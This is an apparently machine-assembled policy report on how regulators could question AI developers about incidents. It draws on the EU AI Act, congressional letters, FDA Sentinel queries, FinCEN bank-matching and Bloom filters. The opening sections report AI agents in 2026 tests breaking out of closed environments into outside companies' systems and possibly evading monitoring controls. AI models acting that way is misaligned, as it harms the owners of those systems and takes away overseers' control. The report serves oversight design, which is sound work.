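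According to *Hugging-Face-Hack*, from the German technology site Hardwareluxx, the Commission distinguishes between simple requests and requests made by formal decision, and has not said which kind OpenAI and Anthropic received. Article 101 does not make that distinction when it lists what the Commission can fine. As of mid-October, the Commission had not found a violation, imposed a penalty or published the companies' answers.

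According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and can use formal powers if these are not enough. Cooperation probably gets information faster than a legal dispute would, but outsiders can't judge a reply given in private, and even the Parliament may not know that the Commission asked.

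### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's break-ins. MLex (2026) explains that the Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models not yet on the market, but does not exempt testing in the real world. It is unclear which applies to a model that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but got out.

Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the Hugging Face breach outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

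Which models took part may explain the difference. One of OpenAI's, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale in July, but OpenAI considered an internal research model that it never released chiefly responsible. The Act would be harder to apply to a breach involving only unreleased models. Anthropic's third intrusion, by a research model it did not plan to release, could be such a case.

The same dispute could affect the Commission's questions, because Article 91 lets it request only what it needs to assess compliance. A developer could refuse to answer questions about an unreleased model by arguing that the Act does not cover it, and the Court of Justice might have to decide. The developer would find it much harder to refuse a question about the security of models already on sale. That may be one reason the August questions were so general. The Commission could learn more about the incidents by asking a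 provider which events it relied on to assess the risks of its released models, since an unreleased model's behavior in testing could be evidence about the next model to go on sale.

### Letters from Congress

US lawmakers asked more specific questions but had less power to compel answers. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI, and 22 wrote to Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. They asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents during tests and whether the models had evaded its controls, citing a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. They asked Anthropic what safety measures it had adopted since its models broke into three companies. They also called for hearings.

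Companies do not have to answer letters from members of Congress. Committees can use subpoenas to compel testimony or documents, but the majority party controls the committees, and Democrats were in the minority. The companies' main reasons to answer were publicity and the risk of annoying lawmakers who might later regulate them.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was in a stronger position because he chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He announced an investigation into OpenAI in a letter dated 9 September, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). He asked 16 detailed questions and requested, by 1 October, records of the company's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity. He accused OpenAI of redacting "many important details" and of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting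 rogue behaviour.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the outside investigators, who were largely satisfied with what OpenAI let them publish. They had agreed not to examine how well the company handled the incident, which was what Hawley was asking about. A redaction that doesn't affect an account of what the agents did could still hide when managers found out.

Hawley's letter is no more binding than the Democrats', but a Senate subcommittee can follow up with a subpoena, subject to its parent committee's rules. If the company defied the subpoena, the Senate could ask a court to enforce it. Federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly lie about something material in an investigation conducted under a congressional committee's authority, but that law would probably not cover a reply to a group of House members acting on their own.

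OpenAI responded publicly to Hawley and to a separate request from Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. This did little to answer Hawley, who had complained about what the report left out.

State attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, a smaller request than asking for an explanation but one that may prove more useful. Ignoring the letter carries no penalty by itself. However, a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties in any later lawsuit, and attorneys general can demand documents under their states' laws. Investigators could then use the preserved logs to answer better questions that come up later.

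| Who asked | What obliges the company to act | Risk in giving a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under Article 91 | A duty in the AI Act, with fines for refusing | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| House Democrats | Nothing beyond public pressure | Mainly embarrassment if the truth comes out |
| Senator Hawley | Nothing at first, but a subpoena could follow | Possible criminal prosecution |
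| State attorneys general | The threat of later lawsuits and legal demands | They asked for documents to be kept, not for answers |

The Commission appears to have by far the strongest formal powers, but its questions were general and it has not published any replies. Congress does better on publicity. An institution could combine these strengths by legally requiring every developer to answer the same specific question and publishing a table that shows at least who answered.

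### Testing the model instead

Officials who can test a model themselves depend less on what its developer tells them. Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information that would let them assess its models. The US government was already reviewing some models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their public release, according to DW, and OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 until July at the government's request. The framework that followed the order is voluntary, so a developer could decline a review, though one that wants government contracts might hesitate.

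Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when a provider's answers are insufficient to judge compliance. It must first consult the board that represents EU member states, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can require access to the model, and a provider that refuses can face the same fine as one that refuses to provide information.

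OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to give access to Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Regnier as saying that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. By late July Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency analyse Mythos, but was still negotiating with the Commission over how to test the model without endangering essential infrastructure or giving Anthropic sensitive information.

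The July regulation addresses that last concern. Evaluators can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, including the model's weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do. Someone testing whether a model could attack a particular power grid would not want the details stored on a company's servers. But if such a test went wrong, as the UK institute's test did in July, the Commission might have the only full record.

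Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If evaluators get a model to write working malware, the developer's opinion that the model falls below the danger threshold matters much less. If they fail, other evaluators with more time or better tools might still succeed. Evaluators should also know whether the developer's safeguards were on, because a test through the public product may understate what the model can do.

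Testing a model would not reveal a past incident, such as a break-in at a company in January, because models do not usually remember earlier test runs. The version that did it may also no longer be in use. Anthropic could rerun the Mythos 5 break-in and estimate how often it would happen again only because it had the original transcript. An outside evaluator would have to ask the developer for that transcript.

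Test results can still help an asker decide how far to believe a denial. Suppose evaluators find that a model left online breaks into an outside system in 0.1% of test runs, and the developer has done 3,000 similar runs with an open connection. If the runs are independent and resemble the evaluators' tests, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With p at 0.95, d still at 0.75 and h at 0.8, the earlier formula gives an 88% chance of an incident even after the developer said no. These numbers are invented. The developer would have to supply the number of runs, but a company would find it harder to justify a false answer about how many tests it ran than about whether one of them counted as a breach.

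### Governments asking one another

By autumn 2026 several governments had their own records of AI incidents. The Commission had OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face, and the UK's AI Security Institute had the logs of its test. Governments could therefore question each other as well as developers.

In September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led a joint statement calling for control of the most advanced models. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, representatives of 21 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it at first, and nine more countries followed. The leaders of the United States and China did not sign. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access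 to assess risks. They asked governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.

On 28 October, after a virtual meeting of the leaders, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot programme in which interested countries would test ways of sharing incident information securely. He wanted it to include near misses, and lessons from governments and from businesses and other organisations that use the models.

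Wong did not specify whether the countries would copy reports into one place or keep their own and answer questions about them. Keeping their own would be easier for the Commission, which must protect business secrets in the documents it collects. The Commission could say how many reports of break-ins it had received in a quarter without disclosing their contents. The participants would still have to avoid double counting, because a company might report the same break-in to several governments.

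The missing signatures matter less for incidents than for hazardous capabilities. American developers that sell in Europe must report serious incidents to the Commission, so the other signatories could learn something about these incidents without the US government's help. But the Commission may never see the results of the federal reviews of unreleased models under Trump's order.

Australia, whose prime minister signed the statement, had a particular interest in such an arrangement after OpenAI's long delay in reporting the break-in at the health statistics portal. Australian officials could have left a standing question with the other governments about any incident affecting a computer system in Australia, but they would have received an answer only if OpenAI had told one of those governments sooner.

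## FDA Sentinel and queries run where the data is kept

The European Commission sends AI developers questions and waits for written answers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also send a program that searches the data. In its Sentinel system, insurers and health systems each run the same program on their own patient records and return a summary. The FDA can use these summaries to find out, without collecting the records, whether a new drug causes more bleeding than an old one.

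Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build a system for detecting risks in medicines already on sale, with data on at least 100 million patients. According to Abbott, in *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons*, the agency chose to use contracts rather than regulations, so it had to persuade data holders to join. Letting them keep their records presumably made that easier.

### From question to answer

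Most of the work happens before anyone submits a query. One insurer's billing system may store a prescription differently from another's, so each partner converts its data into the same layout, the Sentinel Common Data Model. It specifies which tables exist, what each column means and which codes can go in it. The partner keeps the converted copy and, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, controls who can access it.

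The FDA sends its question to the Sentinel Operations Center, which the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute leads. Staff there write a program that specifies the drugs, diagnoses and dates, and send it to the data partners. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and can review the output before releasing it. According to the FDA, the partners then send de-identified results back to the Center. The results are usually totals, such as the number of people who started a drug and the number who later bled. If the FDA needs information about individual patients, the partners first remove direct identifiers. The Center returns or destroys any they miss, according to a privacy assessment from HHS, the FDA's parent department.

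The Center then combines the results by dividing the partners' total bleeds by their total days of treatment, so each partner needs to return both numbers. Suppose one partner finds 2 bleeds in 50,000 days of treatment and another finds 10 in 1,000,000 days. The combined rate is 12 bleeds in 1,050,000 days, or about 1.1 per 100,000 days. Averaging the partners' separate rates of 4 and 1 would give 2.5, which is too high because it weights them equally even though the second partner has 20 times as much data.

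A simple query takes a few months. For the blood thinner dabigatran, the query program went to partners on 1 August 2012 and the FDA announced the result on 2 November.

Sentinel's partners include academic medical centres, healthcare systems and insurers such as Aetna (Sentinel Initiative). As of October 2025, they were gathering new data on 138.7 million people (Sentinel Initiative, 2025). The database also holds 541.5 million patient identifiers going back to 2000, but Sentinel has a double-counting problem too, because some people have more than one identifier after changing insurer.

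The FDA completed 784 Sentinel analyses between 2016 and late 2025, about 80 a year. The agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), minutes of talks with the drug industry, reports that they contributed to 12 drug label changes, four public safety announcements and one product withdrawal.

### Why the answers are fairly reliable

Partners refresh their data regularly, and any refresh can introduce errors. If the number of prescriptions at one insurer halves between refreshes, the most likely explanation is an error in converting the data. The Operations Center therefore checks the data for missing or impossible values and for sudden changes before using it. *Transparency, reproducibility, and replicability of pharmacoepidemiology studies in a distributed network environment* (2024) describes such safeguards at each stage, from converting the data to reporting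 the results.

Every partner also runs identical code, which prevents the differences in interpretation that made developers' replies so hard to compare in 2026. But a standard program handles only the kinds of question its writers planned for. *Using and improving distributed data networks to generate actionable evidence* (Brown, Maro and colleagues, 2020) lists flexibility among the system's needs, along with transparency and reproducibility.

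A patient's bill can contain a code for a bleed even if the patient did not bleed. To test a set of codes, researchers read the medical charts of a sample of patients whose bills contain them. If the charts confirm 90 cases out of 100, the codes have a positive predictive value of 90%. This does not measure how many bleeds the codes missed, which would require reading the charts of patients without the codes.

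Sentinel's partners may decline a query. This does little harm in drug safety, because an insurer that is too busy to take part makes the sample smaller but probably does not bias it. Insurers also have little reason to hide what they find, because other companies make the drugs. When Aetna counts bleeds among people taking dabigatran, for example, it is reporting on a Boehringer Ingelheim product.

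### Dabigatran and the missing denominator

The FDA approved dabigatran, sold as Pradaxa, in October 2010. Doctors prescribe it to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to prevent clots that could cause a stroke. Warfarin, in use for nearly 60 years, had been the usual drug. Both drugs make bleeding more likely.

Within months, the FDA received many voluntary reports of serious and fatal bleeding in people taking dabigatran. Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, explain that the FDA had expected some reports, but the rate was unusually high and exceeded that for warfarin. This conflicted with the main clinical trial, which had found no significant difference in overall bleeding between the two drugs.

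The reports went into a central database, but they gave only the numerator of a rate, and an incomplete one, since nobody has to report every bleed. The denominator was missing because the reports didn't show how many people took each drug or for how long. Doctors may also be more likely to report a bleed on a new drug than on one whose risks they have known for decades. According to CardioExchange's *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran* (2013), FDA officials called this "stimulated reporting" and thought it had distorted the comparison.

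In December 2011 FDA announced that it was using Mini-Sentinel, Sentinel's pilot, to compare the two drugs. The query, set out in Mini-Sentinel's *Modular Program Report*, covered people with atrial fibrillation who started either drug between 19 October 2010 and the end of 2011 and had taken neither in the previous 183 days. A bleed counted if it led to an emergency visit or hospital stay and the patient had not had the same kind of bleed in the 183 days before starting. The denominator was "days at risk", meaning the days' supply the pharmacy dispensed, plus short gaps between prescriptions and up to 10 days after the last one.

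| | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 10,599 | 43,541 |
| Days at risk | 1,032,103 | 4,572,491 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeds | 16 | 160 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeds per 100,000 days | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Brain bleeds | 8 | 109 |
| Brain bleeds per 100,000 days | 0.8 | 2.4 |

(The rates for brain bleeds use very slightly different numbers of users and days.)

If gastrointestinal bleeds had been as frequent with dabigatran as with warfarin, the dabigatran group would have had about 36 instead of 16. The query result was therefore the opposite of what the voluntary reports had suggested, and FDA (2012) published an update on the bleeding risk in November.

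The result depended somewhat on who counted as a new user. Including people who had previously taken warfarin roughly doubled the dabigatran group and raised its gastrointestinal bleeding rate to 2.0. Requiring a full year without either drug lowered it to 1.4. Warfarin's rate stayed between 3.4 and 3.7, so dabigatran's rate was lower under every definition.

Critics questioned whether the two groups were alike. If doctors mostly gave dabigatran, the new drug, to healthier patients, it would look safer than it was. There is good evidence of this problem, called confounding. *Controlling Confounding in a Study of Oral Anticoagulants*, which followed 79,265 patients, found that people starting dabigatran tended to be younger, with fewer kidney problems and less previous bleeding in the upper gut.

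An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose dabigatran causes 20% more bleeds than warfarin at every age. Per 1,000 person-years, the rates are 6 for dabigatran and 5 for warfarin among patients under 75, and 36 and 30 among older patients. If 90% of dabigatran treatment goes to the younger group, its overall rate is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 36 = 9. If warfarin treatment is evenly split between the groups, its overall rate is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 17.5. Dabigatran's overall rate is then about half of warfarin's, even though its rate is 20% higher in both age groups.

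The FDA's query broke the counts down by age, sex and year. But comparing patients on one characteristic at a time does not match them on several at once, and the breakdowns did not include kidney function.

Clinical trials largely avoid confounding because they assign drugs at random. The NHS's summary of the critics' work, *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel*, reports that the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding in the pooled trials was 41% higher on dabigatran than on warfarin.

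The FDA then ran a more careful comparison of more than 134,000 patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. After matching and adjustment, the risk of major gastrointestinal bleeding was 28% higher on dabigatran (95% confidence interval 14% to 44%), according to FDA (2014). The risk of bleeding in the brain was 66% lower, and strokes and deaths were less common. The agency still thought the drug's benefits outweighed its risks and left the label unchanged. Another analysis, of 9,404 Medicare patients, also found more major bleeding on dabigatran, according to MDedge's *Dabigatran raises major bleeding risk*.

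The FDA suggested that age might explain why the Medicare study conflicted with its earlier query, since about a third of the dabigatran users in that query were 65 or younger. Age can't be the whole explanation. In the same units, the query found 5.7 gastrointestinal bleeds per 1,000 person-years on dabigatran, and the Medicare study found 34.2. Even if all 16 bleeds in the query had been among the over-65s, their rate would have been only about 9. The Medicare patients may have been older within that age group, or the two studies may have defined a bleed differently.

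The query was about right on brain bleeding. It found an unadjusted rate among dabigatran patients about a third of the rate among warfarin patients, very close to the Medicare result. This may be partly luck, because the two groups were no more comparable for brain bleeds than for other bleeds. The query missed a real problem with gastrointestinal bleeding that the voluntary reports had pointed to.

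Each partner could have matched similar patients on its own computers before counting, but the program did not require this. Leaving the records with the partners therefore did not cause the mistake.

### The FDA's plan to centralise Sentinel

The FDA now plans to give up the distributed design. In November 2025 it told drug companies that the next version, Sentinel 3.0, would hold the data on one central platform, where FDA staff could analyse the data directly with less outside help. FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026) describes a plan for one contractor to act as a data broker, acquiring and licensing health data for a platform the government already has.

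The current system is still running. In March 2026, Harvard Pilgrim received a bridge contract worth up to $31.7 million that would last 18 months, until about September 2027 (HigherGov, 2026). The FDA does not appear to have awarded the main contracts for the new version yet.

The main attraction of a central copy is probably speed. An analyst who gets a surprising result, like the one for dabigatran, could check the underlying records and try a different method the same day instead of sending every partner a new program.

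Centralising the data would not by itself fix Sentinel's most common failures. According to the FDA, when it judges that Sentinel cannot answer a safety question, the cause is usually a limit of insurance claims data or a gap in the methods. For example, a claim may record a blood test but not its result, and storing the claim centrally would not add the result. The FDA also plans to bring in more detailed clinical data, which would help, but partners could in principle add that to a distributed system too.

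In March 2026 the FDA further centralised its voluntary reports by launching a single platform to replace seven databases that together took in about 6 million reports a year.

Supporters of a central AI registry could reasonably cite this, but the FDA can centralize data because companies already license health data and can remove patients' names from it. No comparable market exists for AI developers' test transcripts, and removing names would not make it safe to share a transcript containing a model's instructions for attacking a power grid. AI regulators may therefore still need the distributed design even if the FDA abandons it.

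### Where AI differs

Unlike an insurer answering a Sentinel query, an AI developer searching its own logs is reporting on its own product. Letting developers decline queries would therefore do more harm, because those with the most to hide would be the most likely to decline. A regulator that copied Sentinel would have to make participation compulsory or at least publish the names of those that refused.

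The closest equivalents to insurers are companies that run other companies' models, such as testing firms, cloud providers and businesses that use AI agents, but they are less separate from AI developers than insurers are from drug makers. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that Amazon has invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and that Google and Microsoft both provide cloud services and develop models.

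AI developers also lack the shared codes that made Sentinel practical. When Sentinel began, American insurers and hospitals already used the same diagnosis codes because they needed them for billing. Developers have had no such reason to agree on a log format, and few share a definition of an incident.

Gailmard and colleagues describe a "data vacuum" about how people use AI and what happens as a result, which makes it hard to tell speculative harms from real ones. They propose collecting reports of adverse events, with mandatory reporting limited at first to severe and narrowly defined cases. As with dabigatran, such reports would give regulators counts of events but not rates. Something like stimulated reporting occurred in AI in the summer of 2026, when a series of disclosures followed OpenAI's announcement in July. Several of the break-ins had happened months earlier, so a surge in a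 monthly graph of disclosures would be a poor guide to when models misbehaved.

### Counting exposure

To compare developers or track a trend, a regulator also needs to know the exposure, meaning how much opportunity there was for an incident. Developers rarely publish this. If developer A reports four break-ins over 2 million hours of agent work with a connection to the outside world, and developer B reports two over 200,000 such hours, B's rate is five times as high.

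An incident rate depends heavily on its denominator. Anthropic's wider search found four break-ins in 481 million transcripts, or fewer than one per 100 million, while its first search found three in about 141,000 test runs, or about two per 100,000. The second denominator is much more useful, because in a great many of the 481 million transcripts the model had no way to reach anyone. Mini-Sentinel faced the same choice. People eligible for its main comparison had about 70 million days of insurance cover, but only about 1 million were days at risk on dabigatran. Dividing the 16 bleeds by 70 million would have made almost any drug look safe.

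A report of no break-ins is also more informative if it includes the number of runs in which one could have happened. If a developer finds none in n similar and independent runs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. That limit is one in 1,000 for 3,000 runs, but one in ten for 30 runs, which is not very reassuring. This assumes that the search would have found a break-in and that the developer would have admitted it.

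Confounding would be a problem too. A developer that runs many hacking tests with the safeguards off will probably have more break-ins than one whose agents mostly book meetings, even if its models are no more dangerous. The regulator would need to compare hacking tests with hacking tests, so developers would have to record the type of each run.

### A common record for the intrusion question

Answering the question about models entering outside systems would require a short record of every agent run. Developers, testing firms and government institutes could each generate these records from their own logs, much as Sentinel's partners convert their billing data.

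| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Early version, never released | Stops "your models" from meaning only those on sale |
| Setting and host | Hacking test at an outside firm | Separates tests from public use and helps to spot duplicates |
| Date and length | 14 May, 6 agent-hours | Gives the exposure |
| Outside connection, as measured | Open | Identifies the runs at risk |
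| Safeguards | Off | Allows fair comparisons |
| Outside systems contacted | Two addresses | Gives the search a starting point |
| Outcome | Access without permission | Counts break-ins, with failed attempts under a separate code |
| Check on the outcome | A person read the transcript | Indicates how far to trust the code |

The connection field has to come from network measurements. If it had been based on Irregular's prompts, which wrongly ruled out internet access, the search would have missed the summer's break-ins.

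A regulator could then send every record holder the same program. Each holder would return the number of runs, agent-hours, attempts and break-ins for each type of run, but keep the transcripts and addresses. If these totals were too sensitive to share, encrypted aggregation could hide each developer's share. The regulator could repeat the query every quarter with little extra work, because most of the work would be in creating the records.

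The outcome field would be the hardest to fill in because nobody assigns a code when an agent breaks into a server, whereas hospitals routinely assign diagnosis codes when they treat and bill patients. Someone would have to search the transcripts, probably with an AI model. If each developer used its own model and instructions, the codes would not be comparable, so it would be better for every record holder to run the same classifier, with the same instructions, on its own computers.

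Reviewers could check the classifier the way researchers check billing codes against medical charts, by reading a sample of the runs it flagged and counting how many were real break-ins. Finding break-ins it missed would be much harder. At a rate of four in 481 million transcripts, reviewers choosing at random would have to read about 120 million to expect to find one. It would take far less work to plant invented break-ins and see whether the classifier flags them, as an evaluator could have done with Anthropic's scan.

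None of this would help much with hazardous capabilities, because whether a model can give serious help with a biological weapon doesn't depend on how many hours it has run. A common record of those capabilities would need to describe the evaluation instead, including which test the developer used, how hard the developer tried to draw out the ability, and whether the safeguards were on.

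## Finding who holds a record among banks and financial intelligence units

Sentinel's staff know whom to query, because any large insurer is likely to cover some people who take a given drug. An investigator tracing a money launderer usually doesn't know which few of thousands of banks hold the suspect's accounts. The investigator has to find those banks, preferably without telling all the others whom the police suspect.

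American investigators send a suspect's name to thousands of financial institutions and wait to hear from any that recognise it. European agencies have exchanged filters, which are scrambled summaries of their records, so that each agency can work out which others to ask. Both methods leave the records where they are. AI regulators have the same problem whenever someone finds traces of an AI agent and does not know which company was running it.

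### Broadcasting names to the banks

The American system is based on section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counter-terrorism law that Congress passed in October 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, has run the system since September 2002.

A request starts with an agency such as the FBI or a state police force. The federal rule, eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions*, requires the agency to certify that it reasonably suspects each person or company it names of money laundering or terrorist activity, based on credible evidence. The agency also supplies identifiers, such as a date of birth or Social Security number, and names one official who can answer banks' questions about the request. FinCEN reviews the request and adds the names to a list on a secure website. Every two weeks it notifies a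 designated contact at each institution that new names have been posted.

Each institution then searches its own records. According to FinCEN (2025), the search covers accounts the subject held in the past 12 months and transactions outside any account in the past six months. Institutions have two weeks to report matches.

A match shows the agency where to look, but the agency still needs a subpoena or other legal process to get documents. The rule calls for account numbers and transaction dates, but FinCEN waived that part and accepts only a match and the name of someone to contact. *FinCEN's 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN's Attention* (2017), by the Treasury Office of Inspector General, describes the problems this causes. An agent might get a subpoena for an account, learn that the match was a single transaction, and need a second subpoena. Agents also wanted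 to know whether a bank had matched a Social Security number or only a name. A developer's one-word "yes" would cause similar problems unless it came with a date and a person to ask.

Banks take little legal risk by answering. Under the rule, a reply counts as information that federal law requires, so the restrictions in two financial privacy laws do not apply to it.

By September 2025 FinCEN had processed 8,125 requests, of which 7,239 concerned money laundering and 886 terrorism. According to the inspector general, FinCEN broadcast 711 requests naming more than 8,500 subjects in fiscal years 2010 to 2012, and institutions reported more than 50,000 matches, or about six per subject. More than 22,000 institutions took part, but only about 2,400 reported a match. The remaining institutions, roughly nine in ten, reported none, though they may not all have searched.

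Agents told the inspector general that the replies were very helpful and almost always arrived on time. But these agents came from the six agencies that had submitted most of the requests, and agencies that had tried the programme and stopped using it might have been less positive. FinCEN's survey of users was little help because it went out 12 to 18 months after a request, when many investigations still had years to run.

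### When no reply could mean no search

An institution that finds nothing does not have to answer, and FinCEN instructs it not to in its fact sheet. The lack of an answer therefore doesn't show whether a bank searched carefully and found nothing or never opened the list.

FinCEN has a practical reason not to require nil replies. According to its December 2016 fact sheet, more than 16,000 institutions were participating. If each had sent a nil reply to every fortnightly list, FinCEN would have received about 416,000 a year.

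The loss from any single bank skipping a search is also small, because that bank is very unlikely to hold a given suspect's account, but the loss across the whole system could be larger. If institutions that skipped their searches held 5% of the matches in those three fiscal years, investigators missed about 2,600 matches, and the replies would not have shown it.

FinCEN and the bank regulators rely on examinations instead. According to *Special Information Sharing Procedures to Deter Money Laundering and Terrorist Activity*, from the council that coordinates US bank regulators (FFIEC), examiners pick a sample of past requests and look for evidence that the bank searched. The evidence might be a log of the bank's downloads from FinCEN's website, or the bank's own record of who searched which records and what they found. The download log is weaker evidence because it shows only that the bank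 received the names.

The bank's own record of a request is better evidence, but the Federal Reserve's *Special Information Sharing Procedures to Deter Money Laundering and Terrorist Activity* explains that banks need not keep one, although FinCEN recommends it. A bank that discovers it missed a search in the past 12 months must get the old list and run the search. If it finds nothing, it need not tell FinCEN, so the investigator never learns that the bank missed the two-week deadline.

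Silence would be much less informative from AI developers, because there are few of them and each may well have something to report. In the earlier example, a "no" from a developer that had searched lowered the chance of an incident from 50% to 29%. If the regulator accepts silence as a "no" and each developer has only a 50% chance of running the search, the chance of an incident falls only to 41%. If nobody searches, it stays at 50%.

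Nil replies from AI developers would also create very little work. The European Commission wrote to more than 30 companies in August 2026, and even asking that many a question every two weeks would produce only about 800 replies a year. A nil reply can be false, but if a developer states in writing that it searched certain logs, an inspector can check the claim and a court can punish a false one, which isn't possible if the developer stays silent.

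### Keeping the question secret

Broadcasting a request reveals to thousands of institutions whom the government suspects. Banks may not tell anyone outside the process that FinCEN has asked for information. They may use the names only to reply, to decide whether to open or keep an account or make a transaction, and to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. Unless a request permits it, they may not send the list to their foreign branches.

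These rules protect the investigation better than the people on the list. FinCEN does not correct old lists when prosecutors drop a case or a suspect turns out to be innocent. It advises banks not to refuse or close an account just because a name appears on a list, but a cautious bank could easily do so and give another reason.

A regulator that broadcast questions to AI developers would need similar rules, particularly for hazardous capabilities. Asking "Does this prompt get your model to help design a pathogen?" would give the prompt to every recipient, including companies with poor security. Asking whether a model had entered a named hospital's network would tell every developer about the hospital's breach. The regulator could give network addresses instead of the hospital's name, but recipients could often look those up.

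### Banks that question one another

Section 314(b) of the same act covers voluntary information sharing between institutions. A bank that notices an odd transfer can ask the bank on the other end about it, and it knows which bank to ask because the transfer identifies both.

The law protects a bank from being sued by a customer for sharing information about them, but only if the bank meets the conditions in eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*. The bank must send FinCEN a notice every year, check that the other institution has done the same, use the information only for permitted purposes, and keep it secure. FinCEN gives participants a list of the others, which helps them check for the notice and also serves as a directory.

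Participation in the section 314(b) programme has grown slowly. The inspector general counted about 4,000 institutions in December 2012, 18% of the number in the compulsory programme, and about 5,500 three years later. FinCEN (2025) reported more than 6,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. That year, only 1,693 institutions mentioned section 314(b) in their suspicious activity reports. They did so in 48,223 reports, about 1% of the total. Banks may use the programme without mentioning it in a report, but its use does not look routine.

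Legal doubt is one likely reason. According to the inspector general, banks were still worried about taking part after FinCEN explained the safe harbour in 2009. FinCEN tried again on 12 June 2026 with a new fact sheet, available in *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)*. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* reports that a bank may now share information about suspected fraud without first finding that someone laundered the proceeds. The fact sheet lists what banks can exchange, including IP addresses, device identifiers and video footage. But Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at a federal bank regulator, pointed out that the statute covers money laundering and terrorist financing, and that no court has tested the safe harbour. A later administration could also withdraw the guidance.

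AI developers would probably be as cautious as banks. A safe harbour for sharing incident information would need to define the incidents in the statute, since a company's lawyers will not rely heavily on a fact sheet. The safe harbour also would not help identify which developer to ask. A bank transfer names the other bank, but an AI agent's traces on a server may not show which developer's model it was using.

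### How European agencies exchanged filters

Every EU country has a financial intelligence unit, a national office that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions and passes useful ones to the police. Money launderers often operate in several countries, so the French unit may need to know whether the Dutch one has a file on the same person. The French unit could ask all the others about every suspect, but that would expose many names to offices with no interest in them.

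The units communicate through a network called FIU.net, which has included a matching method called Ma3tch ("autonomous anonymous analysis"), developed by the Dutch justice ministry. The sending unit chooses which records to include. Its software puts names and dates into a standard format, so that "Jansen, P." and "p jansen" come out the same, then turns the records into a filter, a string of bits from which nobody can read the original names.

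The sender chooses which partners get the filter. A partner applies the same calculations to its own suspects and checks whether each one matches the filter. A hit means the sender probably has a record of the same person, and the partner can then formally request it. The sender does not find out about the hit unless the partner makes that request.

Ma3tch filters are not fully anonymous. FCInet, a government-built system that uses Ma3tch to connect tax and financial crime investigators in several countries, describes the data in its filters as pseudonymised. An outsider who stole a filter would learn very little, but a partner with the same software could test any name against it, including the names of people it had no reason to investigate.

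### Bloom filters and false matches

Ma3tch can use several techniques to build a filter, including the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. A Bloom filter starts as a row of m bits, all 0. To add a record, the sender runs it through k hash functions, each of which turns any text into an apparently random position in the row, and changes the bits at those positions to 1. The sender does this for all n of its records. If a position comes up more than once, its bit stays at 1.

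The recipient tests a name by running it through the same k functions and checking the bits at the resulting positions. If any bit is 0, the name cannot be in the filter, because adding it would have set that bit to 1. If all the bits are 1, the name is probably there, but other records may have set those bits.

The chance of a false match depends on how full the row is. The sender sets kn bits in total, counting repeats, and each time there is a 1 − 1/m chance of missing any particular bit. That bit is therefore still 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very close to e^(−kn/m). The share of 1s is about 1 − e^(−kn/m). A name that is not in the filter matches only if all k of its positions contain a 1, so the false-match rate is roughly:

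(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 1,000 records, 10,000 bits and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7, about half the bits are 1, and the false-positive rate is about 0.8%. The filter takes up 1,250 bytes, less than a typical page of text.

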